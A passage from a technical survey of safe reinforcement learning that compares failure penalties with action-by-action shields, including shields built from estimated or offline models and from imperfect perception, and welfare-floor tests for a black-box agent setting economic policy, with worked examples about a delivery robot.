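The bound assumes that rewards lie in a known range, that harm can't be both inevitable and indefinitely delayed, and that the values are the true optimal ones. The most important assumption here is that each action has exactly one outcome. Thomas and colleagues remark in a footnote that determinism makes safety essentially trivial in models small enough to tabulate, but they focus on continuous states and actions.

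They tested the idea on four simulated walking robots (a hopper, a "cheetah", an ant and a humanoid), where a violation meant falling over or, for the cheetah, touching the ground with its head. Their program learned a model of the robot, used it to simulate ten steps ahead, and set C from the rewards seen so far. Averaged over five runs, it matched or beat several methods that don't learn a model, with a fraction of their violations. Fixing C at higher values reduced violations further but slowed the growth in reward. These are good results for their time, but they don't test the guarantee, because the theorem for learned models requires planning for the worst predicted outcome. The program used the average prediction instead, since planning for the worst case held back exploration.

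### When an unsafe action may turn out well

The derivation holds only if an unsafe action always causes harm, but the delivery robot does not always fall from the ledge. If taking the ledge earned a reward of 10 and then always ended in a fall, a penalty above 4 would be enough. The threshold is instead 174 because the robot incurs the penalty on only one trip in fifty.

In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random outcomes, without experiments. They call an action p-safe if the lowest attainable probability of harm after it is below p. They require every other action to lead to harm within H steps with probability at least q. The resulting bound divides by qγᴴ − p, but they also state that q can't exceed p, which makes the divisor negative. If the highest reward is positive, no penalty then satisfies the inequality used to derive the bound. This is because a "safe"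 action may carry a risk just below p, so raising the penalty lowers its guaranteed value too.

The argument does work if safe actions carry no risk at all and every unsafe action leads to harm within H steps with probability at least q. The same steps then give

C > (r_max − r_min) / (qγᴴ) − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, H = 10 and q = 0.02, the penalty C must exceed 54.3 instead of 0.106. A designer who has only a list of possible outcomes can't use this bound, because the list gives no lower limit for q. For any finite penalty, some probabilities that fit the list would make an unsafe action worth taking.

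### Safe value functions

Massiani and colleagues prove that a finite penalty is also enough for a safe value function, whose optimal policies earn as much as any safe policy can. Their penalty is a single payment on failure, and the threshold in discrete time is

p\* = [ R (1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (r_out − r_in)/γ − V_min ] / γᵀ

T is the longest time the agent can spend outside the safe states before failing, and R is the highest reward available there. The difference r_out − r_in is the best reward for a step that is not safe minus the worst reward for a safe one. V_min is the lowest value of any safe state under the best safe policy. Dividing by γᵀ compensates for discounting, which shrinks the penalty when failure is delayed.

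With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, harm at most ten steps after the unsafe action and V_min = 0, the threshold is 11.6. The bound of Thomas and colleagues is 10.6 when expressed as a single penalty. The threshold is higher by 1 because its formula also allows for a reward in the failing step. If the designer knows that every safe state is worth more than the minimum, the formula gives a smaller penalty.

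In theory, any penalty above the threshold works equally well. An optimal policy that never fails never incurs the penalty, so raising the penalty does not change the value of any safe state.

The exponential growth with T is easiest to see in one of the paper's examples. A robot gets a reward of -1 per unit of time while driving on a shelf and +1 per unit of time while falling off it. With the discount scale used in the paper's plots, the penalty has to exceed about 4.4 for a one-unit fall and about 295 for a five-unit fall. A longer fall requires a larger penalty because it delays the penalty and gives the robot more time to collect rewards.

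Massiani and colleagues therefore advise penalising the earliest of several linked states from which failure is inevitable. A similar change helps the delivery robot. If it is penalised for reaching the wet ramp instead of for falling, a penalty above 35 is enough to rule out the ledge. Falling should still carry a penalty, though, or the robot will choose the riskier "forward" if it ever ends up on the ramp. The designer also has to know that the ramp is dangerous, which a penalty on falling doesn't require.

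The task rewards matter just as much. In another example, a satellite has to stay near a target orbit without crashing or drifting out of radio range. If it is rewarded only for resting exactly at the target, any failure penalty above zero works. If it gets a reward of 1 for being near the target at any speed, the penalty has to be 111, because the satellite can collect rewards while moving too fast to stop. If it instead gets negative rewards for high speed and thruster use, and none for reaching the target, the penalty has to be 136. The discount factor in these examples is 0.6, so failure a few steps away counts for little. A designer can keep the penalty small by giving positive rewards only in states that are surely safe.

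The theorem covers deterministic systems with exactly computed values. Massiani and colleagues expect it to extend to systems with disturbances, but they leave open whether it holds for values that a neural network approximates.

They also show that penalties are unsuitable when the designer accepts some risk. In their example, one action earns a reward of 1 and then leads to failure, and the best policy within the accepted risk takes it with probability 0.1. With a penalty below 10, the optimal policy always takes this action. With a penalty above 10 it never does, and at exactly 10 every probability of taking it is equally good. Since no penalty makes 0.1 the only optimal probability, a designer who wants to allow a limited risk should use something like the risk budgets of the previous section.

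### The Minmax penalty

Random outcomes are part of the problem that Nangue Tasse and colleagues set themselves. They consider tasks that always end, either in a goal or in an unsafe state, with no discounting. Their Minmax penalty is a reward for entering an unsafe state:

R̄ = min { r_min, (r_min − r_max) · D / K }

The diameter, D, is the largest expected number of steps before the task ends, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to finish. The controllability, K, measures how much the agent's choices affect safety. For each pair of policies, we take the largest difference in their chances of ending safely from any state. K is the smallest of these differences over all pairs. Taken literally, this definition makes K zero whenever two policies are equally safe in every state, so it only makes sense if we ignore such pairs, as the paper does in its example.

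The argument is similar to the one for the bound with q. A policy that takes more risk than necessary can gain at most about (r_max − r_min) · D in other rewards, but in some state its probability of ending in harm is at least K higher. A penalty of (r_max − r_min) · D / K therefore cancels the largest possible gain, and any larger penalty makes the extra risk a net loss.

For a single delivery by the robot, the rewards range from 0 to 10. The longest expected run starts on the ramp, under the policy that always goes back and always tries the ledge again, and D is about 2.74 steps. The closest pair of policies always goes back from the ramp and differs only in taking the detour or the ledge. Their chances of a fall from the hall are 0 and about 0.0217, so K is 0.0217. The Minmax penalty is

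10 × 2.74 / 0.0217 ≈ 1,260

This penalty is about seven times the 174 that the robot needs, because the formula has to work for any task rewards within the range. It rises to 12,960 when the slip probability is 0.01.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues also claim that every penalty smaller than the Minmax penalty produces unsafe policies. This isn't true of every task. An agent one step from both a goal worth 1 and lava worth 0 goes to the goal even without a penalty. The Minmax penalty is enough for all tasks, but a particular task may need less.

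Their theorem guarantees only that the probability of harm is as low as possible. For the delivery robot, the lowest possible probability is zero in the hall, so the theorem guarantees that the robot avoids the ledge there, but on the ramp the lowest possible probability is 0.2.

D and K are hard to estimate from experience, so their algorithm instead tracks the lowest and highest values the agent has estimated so far and applies the difference as a penalty whenever the agent enters an unsafe state. This penalty leaves out the division by K. They argue that it still grows with each accident, because accidents reduce the lowest estimate, but they don't prove that it grows enough.

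In the lava grid from the first section, the learned penalty increased with the probability of random moves, and so did the failure rate, since the agent starts next to the lava. In a harder task, a simulated robot had to reach a goal among obstacles, and any collision ended the run. Three comparison methods, two of them with a cost limit of zero, earned high rewards but still failed fairly often. The same basic learner with the estimated penalty failed far less often and earned somewhat less. In a third task, with a single large obstacle, random moves made little difference to this learner's failure rate. These results show that an automatically chosen penalty can beat a poor hand-chosen one, but not that the estimated penalty reaches the level the theorem requires.

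### Policies that never rule an action out

Many current learning algorithms keep the agent exploring by adding a bonus for unpredictability, called entropy, scaled by a number called the temperature. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory of safe value functions to this case. With this bonus, the optimal policy gives every action a positive probability, so no finite penalty makes it completely safe. But for any δ above zero, some finite penalty keeps the probability of each unsafe action in a safe state at or below δ. If the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the policy's most likely action is always safe, and a designer can deploy a policy that takes only that action.

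How well a penalty works depends heavily on the temperature. With a penalty of 200, the delivery robot would choose the ledge about 0.5% of the time at a temperature of 0.1, but about 38% of the time at a temperature of 1. At the higher temperature, the penalty would have to be about 434 to bring the rate back down to 0.5%.

Entropy also has a benefit, because it favours states with many safe options and so keeps the agent away from edges where a mistaken action would be fatal. In the same paper, policies for a pendulum and a hopping robot were trained at higher temperatures and then run on their most likely actions. They withstood more random disturbance than they had met in training, though some of the hoppers did so by standing still. The theory covers deterministic systems, and the evidence for robustness is experimental.

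*The Weakest Link* (2026), which trains language models to reason within a worst-case cost limit, lets the penalty grow without bound. It proves that if an optimal policy's value stays finite as the penalty grows, that policy breaks the constraint with probability zero. The designer then doesn't need to estimate q, because an infinite penalty outweighs any gain at any positive probability. But if every policy carries some risk, they all have a value of minus infinity and can't be ranked. An absolute shield has the same problem in a model without safe states. In practice, the paper checks for at least one policy that meets the cost limit and has a finite return.

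Very large penalties also make learning harder. *CSPO* (2026) notes that they can amplify the variance of neural network updates and make the policy overly cautious. When the constraint is a limit on expected cost, the shape of the penalty also matters. A smooth penalty, such as the square of the amount over the limit, typically matches the constrained problem exactly only as its coefficient goes to infinity, while some penalties with a kink at the limit can match it with a finite coefficient.

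### Penalties and per-action tests compared

The two approaches require different knowledge. An absolute per-action test requires a model of the unsafe states and every action's possible outcomes, but not probabilities or rewards. Writing this model is laborious. The shielding software of Pranger and Könighofer requires the user to supply a model in a specialised language and a function that translates the agent's observations into the model's states. They describe modelling as the main obstacle left once the software is in place. An agent learning from penalties only has to receive one when it reaches an unsafe state. But to prove that the penalty is large enough, the designer needs the reward range, the time to harm and, when outcomes are random, a lower limit on the probability of harm. This is less information than a full model contains, but it is hard to obtain without one.

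The difference is greater during training, because a shield can protect the agent from the first step, whereas an unshielded agent without a model learns about the penalty by incurring it. Suppose the delivery robot estimates the value of "ledge" by averaging the results of its trips, with a penalty of 200. The true values of "ledge" and "detour" differ by only 0.52, while the result of a single ledge trip has a standard deviation of about 29. The robot needs roughly 3,200 ledge trips, with 64 falls among them, before the typical error of its average is as small as that difference. A penalty of 1,000 cuts this to about 73 trips and one or two falls, so a penalty just above the threshold is a poor choice for a simple learner, even though it is high enough in theory. Early luck can also mislead the robot, since it has a 36% chance of making 50 ledge trips without a fall.

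A dominance condition keeps a trained policy safe only if the policy ranks the actions correctly. With the penalty of 200, "detour" is worth 6 and "ledge" 5.48. If the robot underestimates "detour" and overestimates "ledge" by more than 0.26 each, it takes the ledge. A neural network could easily make an error of 0.26, which is about 4% of the detour's value. In general, estimates that are all within e of the true values guarantee a safe choice only if the best safe action is worth over 2e more than every unsafe one. A per-action test with a correct model doesn't depend on the learned values.

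Penalties still have advantages. A penalised policy needs no extra component at run time, so the robot doesn't have to store a table of safe actions or stop to simulate a recovery. The designer doesn't need to compute the safe set first, which may be impossible in a large or continuous system, and can instead identify it from the values. Massiani and colleagues show that if the only reward is a penalty for failure, a state in their deterministic setting is safe exactly when its optimal value is zero.

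Penalties also rank actions when none of them passes an absolute test. On the wet ramp both actions fail the test, but with a penalty of 200, "back" is worth −35.2 and "forward" −95, so the policy picks "back", the less risky action, without a separate fallback.

A designer can combine the two by using a post-shield and penalizing the robot for each unsafe action it *proposes*. Proposing the ledge is then worth 6 minus the penalty, so any positive penalty makes "detour" the better choice, whatever the slip probability. *RECREG* (2026) gets a similar ranking by giving every unsafe action a value of 0 in a task with no negative rewards. A safe action then never ranks below an unsafe one, but the two can tie, for example when no reward is within reach. The policy has to break such ties in favour of the safe action.

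## Keeping the guarantee when the model is estimated from data

A shield with a risk threshold requires the probability of each outcome, which a designer usually has to estimate from data. Suppose the delivery robot makes 20 trial trips along the ledge and slips onto the wet ramp twice. The obvious estimate of the slip probability is 0.1. The lowest attainable risk for "ledge" is then 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so a shield with a threshold of 0.05 allows it.

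If the true slip probability is 0.3, however, 20 trips produce two slips or fewer about 3.5% of the time. The true risk is then 0.06, and the shield allows an action it should block. If the true probability is 0.1, there is a 12% chance of seeing no slips. The estimate is then zero, and even a shield with a threshold of zero allows the ledge.

The remedy is to keep a set of plausible models and require the guarantee to hold in all of them. If the slip probability could be anything from 0.05 to 0.3, the worst case for "ledge" is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the shield blocks that action. With more data, the interval may narrow enough for the shield to allow it again. After 10 slips in 100 trips, a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.18, and the worst case falls to 0.035.

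### Why the average model is not enough

Planning with the average of the plausible models can produce an unsafe policy. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) show this in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, where they call a policy safe if the agent, when recalled, can still return to its starting state with at least a chosen probability. In their example, which has two equally likely models, repeating a certain action is safe in the average model but unsafe given the uncertainty about which model is correct.

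Suppose, for example, that a robot goes through a door that closes behind it, and that from the other side the door either always opens or never does, with equal probability. In the average model, the door opens on half of all attempts, so a robot that keeps trying gets out within ten attempts with probability 99.9%, and eventually with certainty. The real robot has a 50% chance of being stuck for ever. The average model treats the attempts as independent, but they all depend on the same unknown fact, which is whether the door opens from that side.

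The average model can also overestimate the risk. If the ledge's slip probability is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, the average model gives an 18% chance of a fall in ten ledge deliveries, while the correct figure is about 17%.

Moldovan and Abbeel also reject the weaker requirement that every plausible model contain some way back. In another of their examples, the way back differs between two models, so an agent that doesn't know which model is right has no single return policy it can rely on.

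Deciding whether a safe policy exists under this kind of uncertainty is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore keep the average model but add a correction, which is never positive, for each action:

σ(s, a) = Σ E[ min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a)) ]

Here P is the uncertain probability, p is its average, E averages over the plausible models, and the sum runs over the next states s′. If getting back earns a reward of 1, a policy's value in the corrected model is never higher than its true probability of getting back. This bound is valid but very cautious for the door, where σ is −0.5 per attempt. In the average model, the door takes two attempts on average, so the corrected value is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, while the true probability is 0.5.

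### From samples to intervals

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* presents a method that plans for the worst plausible model instead of a corrected average. A program first runs every action in every state of a simulator many times and counts the next states. It turns each count into a Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for an unknown probability. If each interval misses the true value with probability at most τ, and the model has ψ transitions, then all the intervals contain their true values with probability at least 1 − ψτ.

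In the delivery robot's model, "ledge", "back" and the ramp's "forward" each have two possible outcomes, so there are six uncertain transitions. For an overall confidence of 95%, each interval may have a 0.05 / 6 ≈ 0.0083 chance of missing the true probability. The table assumes that the observed frequencies match the true probabilities.

| Samples per action | Highest plausible slip probability | Highest plausible risk of "back" | Worst-case risk of "ledge" |
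| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.205 | 0.324 | 0.066 |
| 1,000 | 0.128 | 0.235 | 0.030 |

With a threshold of 0.05, 100 samples per action are no longer enough, because the errors in the two probabilities multiply. A thousand samples are enough, but collecting them on a real robot would involve about 700 falls from the ramp. The guarantee doesn't cover this data collection, so the method suits designers who have a good simulator.

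Intervals also can't show that an outcome is impossible. The paper therefore assumes either that the designer knows which transitions exist or that every existing transition has a probability of at least p_min, a known value. In the second case, the program rules out unseen outcomes once the lower limits for the outcomes it has seen add up to more than 1 − p_min. With p_min = 0.01 and a 99% interval, ruling out any other outcome of the detour takes 528 detours that all end in the hall. A one-in-a-million chance of falling on the detour would violate the assumption, and the samples would almost certainly not reveal it.

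### An adversary inside the intervals

The program then treats the model as a game. The agent chooses an action, and an adversary chooses any probabilities within the intervals, provided that they add up to 1. Let β(s) be the lowest risk the agent can secure from state s against this adversary. It is 1 in an unsafe state, and elsewhere

β(s) = minₐ max Σ μ(s′) β(s′)

where the maximum is over the plausible distributions μ for action a in state s.

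The adversary may choose different probabilities on each visit, although the real slip probability presumably stays the same. It also chooses the probabilities for each action separately. If one leak makes two ledges wet, slips on the first are evidence about the second, but the intervals don't reflect this. These simplifications make the shield more cautious but keep the calculation efficient.

The shield uses the same kind of risk budget as *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, with β(s′) as the least that a next state may receive. The difference is that the average budget of the next states, q(s′), must now stay within the current budget q for every plausible distribution:

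max Σ μ(s′) q(s′) ≤ q

Suppose the slip probability lies between 0.05 and 0.3 and the ramp's probabilities are known. To take the ledge, the delivery robot has to reserve 0.2 for the ramp, which could use up 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. This exceeds its budget of 0.05, so the robot can't always take the ledge, but it may do so with probability 5/6 and take the detour otherwise. If more data lower the upper limit to 0.18, the robot can always take the ledge on its first delivery, with a budget of about 0.017 left at the ledge's end.

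### What the theorems guarantee

The soundness theorem guarantees that a policy that follows the shield's rule can always continue to follow it, and that its risk stays within the threshold whatever the adversary does. The theorem requires a finite safety model, though the full environment may be larger. It also holds if β is replaced by any upper bound that is 1 in every unsafe state, at least the right-hand side of β's equation in every other state, and at most the threshold in the starting state.

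The same holds in the real environment if the true probabilities lie within the intervals. The designer therefore has to accept both the risk that the data are misleading and the risk that the agent is unlucky. With 95% confidence and a threshold of 0.05, the probability of harm is at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.098. Lowering the threshold to 0.001 only reduces this bound to about 0.051, so a very strict threshold achieves little unless the confidence is equally high.

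The optimality theorem says that for every policy that is safe against all adversaries, some policy that follows the shield's rule earns almost as much. If the total reward is always between −B and B, the loss is at most 2Bε, where

ε = e / (e + r)

Here e is the largest error in β, and r, which must be positive, is the threshold minus β at the start. With e = 0.001 and r = 0.01, the loss is at most about 0.18B. If β is exact, there is no loss.

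The theorem also assumes that the shield's observations determine anything its model leaves out. Suppose a robot takes the ledge only for urgent parcels, but the shield doesn't observe which parcels are urgent. The robot's total risk then depends on how often urgent parcels arrive, so the shield can't certify the policy even if it is safe.

Another theorem compares the shielded agent with the best safe policy in the *true* model. For discounted rewards of at most Z per step, the loss is at most 2Z / (1 − γ) times the smallest value, over all T, of

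ε + γᵀ + (Tη + Δ) / (κ + Tη + Δ)

where η is the largest error in the learned probabilities, Δ is the resulting error in β, and κ is how far below the threshold some policy can keep the risk. This bound is very loose. For the delivery robot, κ can be at most 0.05. With γ = 0.99 and an η of only 0.001, the bound is about 1.8 times everything the robot could ever earn, even if ε and Δ are zero. The theorem is useful mainly because it shows that the loss disappears as the data and the calculation of β become exact.

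### Two definitions of a shield

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes its shield as both safe and minimally restrictive. This is compatible with the impossibility theorem of Heck and colleagues because the papers define shields differently.

Heck and colleagues define a shield as receiving only the run so far and the policy's proposed choice. The robust shield consists of a monitor that tracks the budget and a rule that lists the permitted combinations of actions and next budgets. A policy that uses it must also declare its budgets.

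The papers also use different notions of permissiveness. Heck and colleagues require a fully permissive shield to leave every safe policy unchanged. The optimality theorem requires only that each safe policy have a counterpart that declares suitable budgets and earns almost as much.

A designer could make declarations unnecessary by fixing the budgets in advance, say at 0.5 for both heads and tails in the coin example. This would be a shield in the sense of Heck and colleagues, and their theorem would apply. The shield would be safe, but it would interfere with any policy that always takes the fatal action on heads, even one that is harmless on tails.

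### Testing point estimates against intervals

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tests interval shields on two versions each of a media-streaming problem, a grid world with bombs, and Pacman. The intervals came from between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state and had an overall confidence of 95%. The paper compares these shields with one based on the exact probabilities and one based on point estimates, averaging the results over three training runs.

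With small and moderate samples, the point-estimate shield often earned high rewards but frequently broke the safety threshold. The interval shields kept to the threshold in these tests, but earned less when data were scarce. On a slippery version of Pacman, the smallest samples gave intervals so wide that no shield could meet the threshold in the worst case. As the samples grew, the rewards approached those of the shield with exact probabilities.

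Each evaluation consisted of 15 episodes. A policy that breaks the rule in 5% of episodes has a 46% chance of completing all 15 without a violation. The experiments therefore give stronger evidence that point estimates fail than that the interval shields meet a particular threshold.

### Shielding from a fixed dataset

Sometimes a designer has only a log of what an earlier policy did. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) build a shield from such a log. They assume the designer knows the unsafe states, the target states and which transitions exist, but not the transition probabilities.

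Their intervals extend a distance h on either side of an estimate, where

h = √( ln(2/τ) / 2N )

N is the number of times the log contains the action in that state, and τ is the accepted probability that the interval misses the true value. The interval comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is simple but gives wider intervals than necessary. For the delivery robot, with 100 ledge trips and τ = 0.0083, it gives an upper bound of 0.27 on the slip probability, while the Clopper-Pearson method gives 0.205.

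The shield allows an action if the worst-case probability of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state exceeds 1 − θ, where θ is the risk threshold. This probability is calculated as if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. If the log contains no ledge trips, almost any slip probability is plausible, so the shield blocks "ledge" unless θ is large. The shield therefore tends to restrict the agent to actions the earlier policy tried often.

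The theorem guarantees, "with high probability", that every action the shield allows also passes the test in the real environment. This probability concerns the dataset, not how often the agent avoids harm. It was at least 90% in the experiments, so up to one dataset in ten could produce intervals that miss the true values. Galesloot and colleagues ignore past risk to keep the calculation manageable, so small risks can add up over many actions, as they do when the robot takes the ledge on every delivery.

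The theorem also assumes that every state has an action that passes. The delivery robot's model violates this at θ = 0.05, because the lowest risk on the ramp is 0.2. In such states, the implementation allows the action whose risk is closest to the threshold and any others with a similar risk, which is sensible but has no guarantee.

I would also treat the stated confidence with some caution, because Hoeffding's inequality applies to the observed frequency, but the implementation centres its intervals on an estimate that also depends on prior assumptions. This difference can matter when there is little data.

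Galesloot and colleagues use the shield with methods that improve on the earlier policy. One of these, SPIBB, keeps the earlier policy's probabilities for actions that are rare in the log and optimises only the others. This is risky if the earlier policy was unsafe. The shielded version first removes the actions that the shield blocks from the earlier policy and divides their probability equally among the allowed ones.

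The experiments covered four tasks, with 1,000 runs of each experiment. With small datasets, the shielded methods got more reward on average than the unshielded ones, and their advantage was usually even larger in the worst 1% of runs. In Pacman, the largest task with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. On a slippery frozen lake with holes, shielded agents with little data stayed out of the holes but didn't reach the goal.

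In some tasks, the shielded version of the earlier policy got worse with more data, because narrower intervals let more actions pass the fixed threshold and some of these were riskier. The paper also judges safety largely by whether the average reward is positive. A negative average shows that the policy sometimes reaches unsafe states, but a policy with a positive average may reach them too.

### Using the same data twice

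A confidence statement can fail if a program uses the data to choose what the statement is about. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) run into this problem in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, where they look for a set of states in which some policy can keep the agent for N steps with high probability. They assume that the transition probabilities are linear in known features, so data from one state can inform estimates for others, even in a continuous space.

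Hashimoto and colleagues' method takes a set of states and conservatively estimates which of them let the agent stay inside the set. For a set chosen in advance, the estimate is right with a stated confidence. But the program then discards the states that fail and tests the smaller set, repeating this until nothing changes. The final set therefore depends on the data, and errors that make a set look safe also make the program more likely to choose it. For this reason, they call the result a candidate and say it needs separate certification.

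The interval methods avoid this difficulty within a single calculation because, with the stated confidence, all their intervals are correct simultaneously. Any set or policy the program derives from them has the same guarantee. But a designer can reintroduce the problem by collecting data until the shield allows "ledge", because each new look at the data is another chance for a misleading interval. The designer should fix the sample size in advance or divide the accepted error among the planned looks.

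### Uncertainty about the current state

A perfect model of the environment doesn't guarantee safety if the agent is wrong about which state it is in. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) considers an aircraft that steers along a taxiway, using a camera and a neural network to estimate its position.

They use conformal prediction, which replaces the network's single estimate with a set of possible states. The designer calibrates the method on images that the network didn't see in training and whose positions are known. For a new image from the same distribution, the set contains the true state with probability at least 1 − α.

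The shield allows an action only if it would allow that action in every state in the set. Suppose the set contains "slightly left of the centre line" and "far left". If the shield allows going straight or right in the first state and only right in the second, the aircraft must go right. If a blurred image gives the set "far left" and "far right", there may be no action that the shield allows in both states, and the aircraft has to stop or hand over control.

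Scarbro and colleagues aim for a local guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − α, an allowed action leaves available some policy whose risk over the next n steps is at most λ, assuming perfect perception from then on. They note that this would be easy to prove if the calibration images had the same distribution as those the agent sees in operation. This is hard to ensure because the agent's actions affect what it sees. Even if the distributions match, errors can accumulate. With α = 0.05 and independent errors, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 sets misses the true state.

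A global guarantee limits the risk of a whole run. Scarbro and colleagues prove one only for agents with perfect perception. If the shield allows only actions whose lowest attainable risk is at most λ, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ᵏ

This requires a safe start and at least one allowed action in every state the agent reaches. For the delivery robot, λ must be at least 0.2, or the robot could get stuck on the ramp. With λ at 0.2, the bound on the risk over ten deliveries (20 steps) is about 99%, although the true risk is 18% even if the robot always takes the ledge.

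For the aircraft, the risk of the whole system is instead estimated using a model of how often the network confuses one position with another. The system was less likely to reach an unsafe state with the conformal shield than with a shield that assumed perfect perception. This result depends on the error model being accurate.

### If the true model lies outside the set

The true model may lie outside the set because the sample was misleading, the designer left out an outcome, or the environment changed after the data were collected. A small error adds little risk over a short period. If, for each action, the true probability of any group of outcomes differs by at most η from its probability under some model in the set, then T steps can add at most Tη to the risk. A designer who knows a value for η can build a margin into the test, as a method in the next section does.

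Even tiny errors in the model matter over long periods. Suppose the model gives the detour zero chance of causing a fall, but in reality it causes one once in 10,000 trips. After 1,000 deliveries, the robot has about a 10% chance of having fallen, although the shield guaranteed zero risk.

The designer can keep counting outcomes after deployment to check whether they still fit the model. If the highest plausible slip probability is 0.3, then 12 or more slips in 20 trips should happen at most about 0.5% of the time. A designer who sees that many slips should assume that the floor has changed and stop relying on the intervals. An absolute shield would still work, since it doesn't use the probabilities.

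## Restricting a black-box agent action by action

A shield tests an agent's actions, so the designer doesn't need to know the agent's aims. This makes shields attractive for black-box agents, whose aims nobody can inspect, such as a policy built on a large language model. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) considers the extreme case of an agent that sets tax rates and public spending.

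Nobody can list all the unsafe states of a society, so Berdoz and Wattenhofer measure harm by how satisfied people are. Each citizen rates a state on a scale from U_min to U_max, and the state's social welfare combines these ratings into one number, for example by averaging them. An action's reward r(s, a) is the expected social welfare of the next state. V_π(s) is the value of state s under policy π, and V\*(s) is its value under an optimal policy. In the examples below, ratings run from 0 to 1, social welfare is the average rating and the discount factor γ is 0.9, so the discounted sum of rewards is always between 0 and 10.

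### Two conditions on the policy

A policy is *probably approximately aligned* if, in any given state,

V_π(s) ≥ V\*(s) − ε

with probability at least 1 − δ. The policy may fall short of the best attainable welfare by at most ε. The condition allows for a small chance of failure because the planner works with random samples, which can mislead it.

The weaker condition, which Berdoz and Wattenhofer call *safe*, concerns what each action leaves possible. For every action a that the policy may take in state s,

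E[ V\*(s′) ] ≥ ω

must hold with probability at least 1 − δ. E is the average over the next states s′, and ω is a welfare floor that the designer chooses. Here this inequality takes the place of the requirement that every foreseeable outcome be a safe state.

Suppose the best attainable future is worth 9 and the floor is 6. A policy that achieves 7 fails the first condition for ε = 1 but may well meet the second. If the best attainable future is worth only 5, an optimal policy meets the first condition, but no action meets the second.

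To use the first condition, a designer has to compute a near-optimal policy or prove that the agent's policy is close to such a policy. The second condition applies to one action at a time, so a designer can impose it on an agent without knowing how the agent chooses. It compares each action with a fixed floor, whereas a dominance condition compares each action with the other actions.

### How accurate the model must be

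Both conditions depend on a world model, which gives an estimated probability p̂ for each next state. Berdoz and Wattenhofer measure its error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true probabilities p,

D(p ‖ p̂) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) ln [ p(s′ | s, a) / p̂(s′ | s, a) ]

which is zero when the two agree. They prove that a planner can compute a probably approximately aligned policy if, for every state and action,

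D(p ‖ p̂) < ε² (1 − γ)⁶ / 8ΔU²

where ΔU is U_max − U_min. With ε = 1, a tenth of the range of possible futures, the limit is 1.25 × 10⁻⁷. For an event that happens half the time, the model's probability may then be off by about 0.025 percentage points. It would take some four million observations to bring the typical error of an estimate down to that size. With γ = 0.99 and ε again a tenth of the range, the figure is 40 billion.

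The divergence is also infinite if the model assigns zero probability to any outcome that can happen, and the theorem then guarantees nothing. Berdoz and Wattenhofer conclude that such policies are unlikely to become a primary tool for social decisions. They instead use the planner's estimates to restrict another policy.

### Testing an action

In this notation, the optimal value of an action is

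Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ V\*(s′) ]

The requirement that E[V\*(s′)] be at least ω is therefore the same as

Q\*(s, a) ≥ γω + r(s, a)

The designer knows neither side exactly. The reward can't exceed U_max, so putting U_max in its place makes the test stricter and never laxer. For the left side, the planner computes an estimate Q̂. It draws K next states from the world model and asks n of the N citizens how they would rate each one, which gives the immediate welfare. It then draws C next states, estimates the value of every action in each of them in the same way, and continues to a depth of H steps. If Q̂ is within α of the true value, an action is sure to meet the condition when

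Q̂(s, a) ≥ γω + U_max + α

With a floor of 6, the right side is 0.9 × 6 + 1 = 6.4 plus the margin.

Using U_max can rule out actions that meet the floor. An action with an immediate welfare of 0.5 and a future worth 6.2 meets the floor, but its value is 0.5 + 0.9 × 6.2 = 6.08, so it fails even if every estimate is perfect. The designer could avoid this by comparing only the future's estimated worth with the floor, since the planner already computes it and the same margin covers its error.

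### The error margin

The margin α is the sum of three parts:

- model error: 2ΔU d′ / (1 − γ)², where d′ = √min(d/2, 1 − e⁻ᵈ) and d is the largest divergence for any state and action
- sampling error: L / (1 − γ) times [ √((N − n) / nNΓ) + ΔU / √(2K) + γΔU / ((1 − γ)√(2C)) ]
- horizon error: γᴴ ΔU / (1 − γ)

More computation doesn't reduce the model error. Because d is a maximum over all states and actions, one poorly understood action raises the margin for every other action. A designer can respond by not delegating that action to the agent.

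The first term in the brackets of the sampling error comes from polling only some of the citizens and is zero when n = N. Γ depends on how the ratings are combined and equals 1/ΔU² for the average. The theorem excludes a welfare measure that counts only the worst-off person, because a poll can easily miss that person. The second and third terms come from estimating the immediate and future welfare from finitely many sampled next states. The factor L is √ln(12 (C|A|)ᴴ⁻¹ / δ), where |A| is the number of actions. It appears because the estimate relies on a tree of smaller estimates that must all be accurate at once.

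The horizon error covers the welfare after step H, which the planner ignores. A safety test doesn't seem to need this term, because ratings are never negative and ignoring the later ones can only make the estimate too low. The model error could also be half as large, because the proof uses a looser inequality than it needs.

With the margin as printed and a floor of 6, even an action that leads to a perfect future can't pass unless d′ is below 0.018. That allows an error of about 1.8 percentage points for an event that happens half the time, which is far more lenient than 0.025 points but still strict for a model of an economy. The planner also has to look at least 17 steps ahead. Even with two actions and only ten samples at each point, which is far too few for a useful margin, the tree has 20¹⁶ branches, about 7 × 10²⁰. Berdoz and Wattenhofer claim only that the amount of computation doesn't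 depend on the number of states, not that their method is efficient.

Measuring d exactly requires knowing the true probabilities. Berdoz and Wattenhofer suggest using a conservative estimate, which serves the same purpose as the sets of plausible models in the previous section. If the designer underestimates d, the guarantee no longer holds.

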